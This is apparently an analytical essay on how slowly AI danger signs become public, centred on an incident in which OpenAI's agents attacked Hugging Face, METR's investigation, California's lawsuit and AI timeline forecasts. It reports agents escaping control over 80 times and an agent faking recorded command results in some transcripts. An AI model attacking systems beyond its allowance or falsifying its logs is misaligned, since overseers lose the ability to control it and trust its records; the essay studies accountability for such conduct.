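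The agreement with OpenAI still left out the questions most relevant to disclosing what the company knew. It covered the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the company's systems or how good the company's own investigation was. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but the public had to rely on OpenAI to learn what its staff had seen in May.

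One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that federal investigators have after an air accident, and suggested a law requiring it after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work.

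Stored logs make AI incidents easier to reconstruct than the industrial cases were. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally take. Lawyers had only the letters that someone had kept, and they needed decades to piece together what Sumner Simpson knew.

But logs help only if someone reads them and acts, which did not happen in May. They may also be less reliable than old letters, because the agents under investigation can try to change them. Greenblatt reports that an agent had faked the recorded result of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes METR saw were obvious tests, and it found no sign that agents had altered the original source of the transcripts.

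### Staff who leave, and the cost of being open

California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so people who have seen a danger sign at one AI developer can easily take what they know to another. This spreads knowledge within the industry more than it informs the public, especially when people leave without documents.

The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their warning is serious, but it is an opinion about the future, not evidence of a particular incident. The company disclosed what the agents had done in May after the attack, although some staff already knew about it.

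Voluntary publication did more to make the facts public. OpenAI published a technical report within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and no tobacco company ever did anything comparable. Exxon's example is less reassuring, because it also published its research at first and later cast doubt on the science. According to Casper and colleagues, the code and methods behind most leading AI systems were widely available before 2020, but developers have since become more selective about what they release. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything in August.

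Companies have a legal reason to write less down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a flaw may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a case in which a company's internal communication about risks counted against it in court.

The same problem applies to publishing. California's charge that OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack closely matches what OpenAI had acknowledged in its own report. Other developers may conclude that publishing such admissions will count against them.

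Casper and colleagues would therefore make record-keeping compulsory. Their 15 proposals include duties to assess risks and report incidents, and they would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its rivals. They call the burden light because the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things. A duty to report would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, but DuPont was under such a duty and still did not report its workers' blood results. A company also can't report a danger if the people who saw it didn't recognise it as one.

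### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state began investigating because of the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the state's law against unfair business practices.

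Injured people were the usual plaintiffs in the older cases. The obvious plaintiff in OpenAI's case was Hugging Face, but OpenAI (2026) described the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident. A state can sue without an injured customer. California argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning it interfered with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

Without a trial, the state had already learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. It knew this within seven weeks of serving a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI otherwise supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Smalley, OpenAI told reporters that it had been transparent and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified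 by every major AI lab". Every major lab may have seen such behaviour in its agents, but that does not answer the complaint about undisclosed incidents.

If the case survives, the state can use discovery to get more. Earlier cases suggest this will take years. Robert Bilott sent DuPont's papers to regulators less than two years after suing, and Minnesota's tobacco files opened to the public about three and a half years after the state sued. For a case filed in November 2026, those intervals would end in mid-2028 and mid-2030. It could also take longer. Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 and was still fighting over discovery in 2026.

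The public might not see the documents even then. OpenAI could ask for a protective order or settle, although a state can insist on publication as part of a settlement, as Minnesota did. Another lawsuit could obtain the documents first. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

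### The delays against a forecast for 2027

Some forecasters expect AI to become far more powerful before any of these lawsuits is likely to yield its documents. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

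The forecasters' biggest piece of evidence was a report that METR published on 5 November after investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is the figure the forecasters use. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4 per cent.

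Outsiders cannot fully check this evidence. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this. Some of the information that would help the public judge how soon to worry is therefore also confidential.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, its members had brought their estimates for a similar milestone forward by more than a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Between those two publications, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable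 progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They deserve credit for checking their predictions, but a forecast that can move by years within months could easily move again.

The next table shows how much the date matters. It assumes that someone inside a company first noticed a danger sign on the day of the November forecast, and that the chance of exposure stays constant over time. The last column shows the result if the forecast is four years too early.

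| Time by which half of such danger signs are public | Chance of being public by the end of 2027 | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as at OpenAI | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 7 years, as at Boeing | 11% | 40% |
| 38 years, the industrial median | 2% | 9% |
| 3 months for a third, 38 years for the rest | 33% | 39% |

The bottom row allows for the possibility that the quick disclosures of 2026 are a minority and that most danger signs stay hidden for much longer. The one-third share comes from OpenAI's disclosure of 27 out of more than 80 incidents, and the 38 years assumed for the rest comes from the industrial cases. If AI developers behave roughly this way, two in three danger signs would still be hidden when the forecasters expect AI to take over AI research.

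If the forecast is right, internal documents that come out through lawsuits will mostly arrive too late to warn anyone, though they could still help decide who was to blame. The public would have to rely on victims who notice an attack and on subpoenas, outside evaluators and the companies' own reports, which have all produced information within months. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow down because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. A pause would also give slower routes, such as lawsuits, time to work.

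If the forecast is wrong by several years, California's suit could produce documents while they are still useful, and waiting for better evidence would do less harm. That would strengthen Casado's case against regulating early. But most of the secrets that take longest to come out would still be hidden in 2031. Developers could also become less open over time, as Exxon did, and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is only a few months old.
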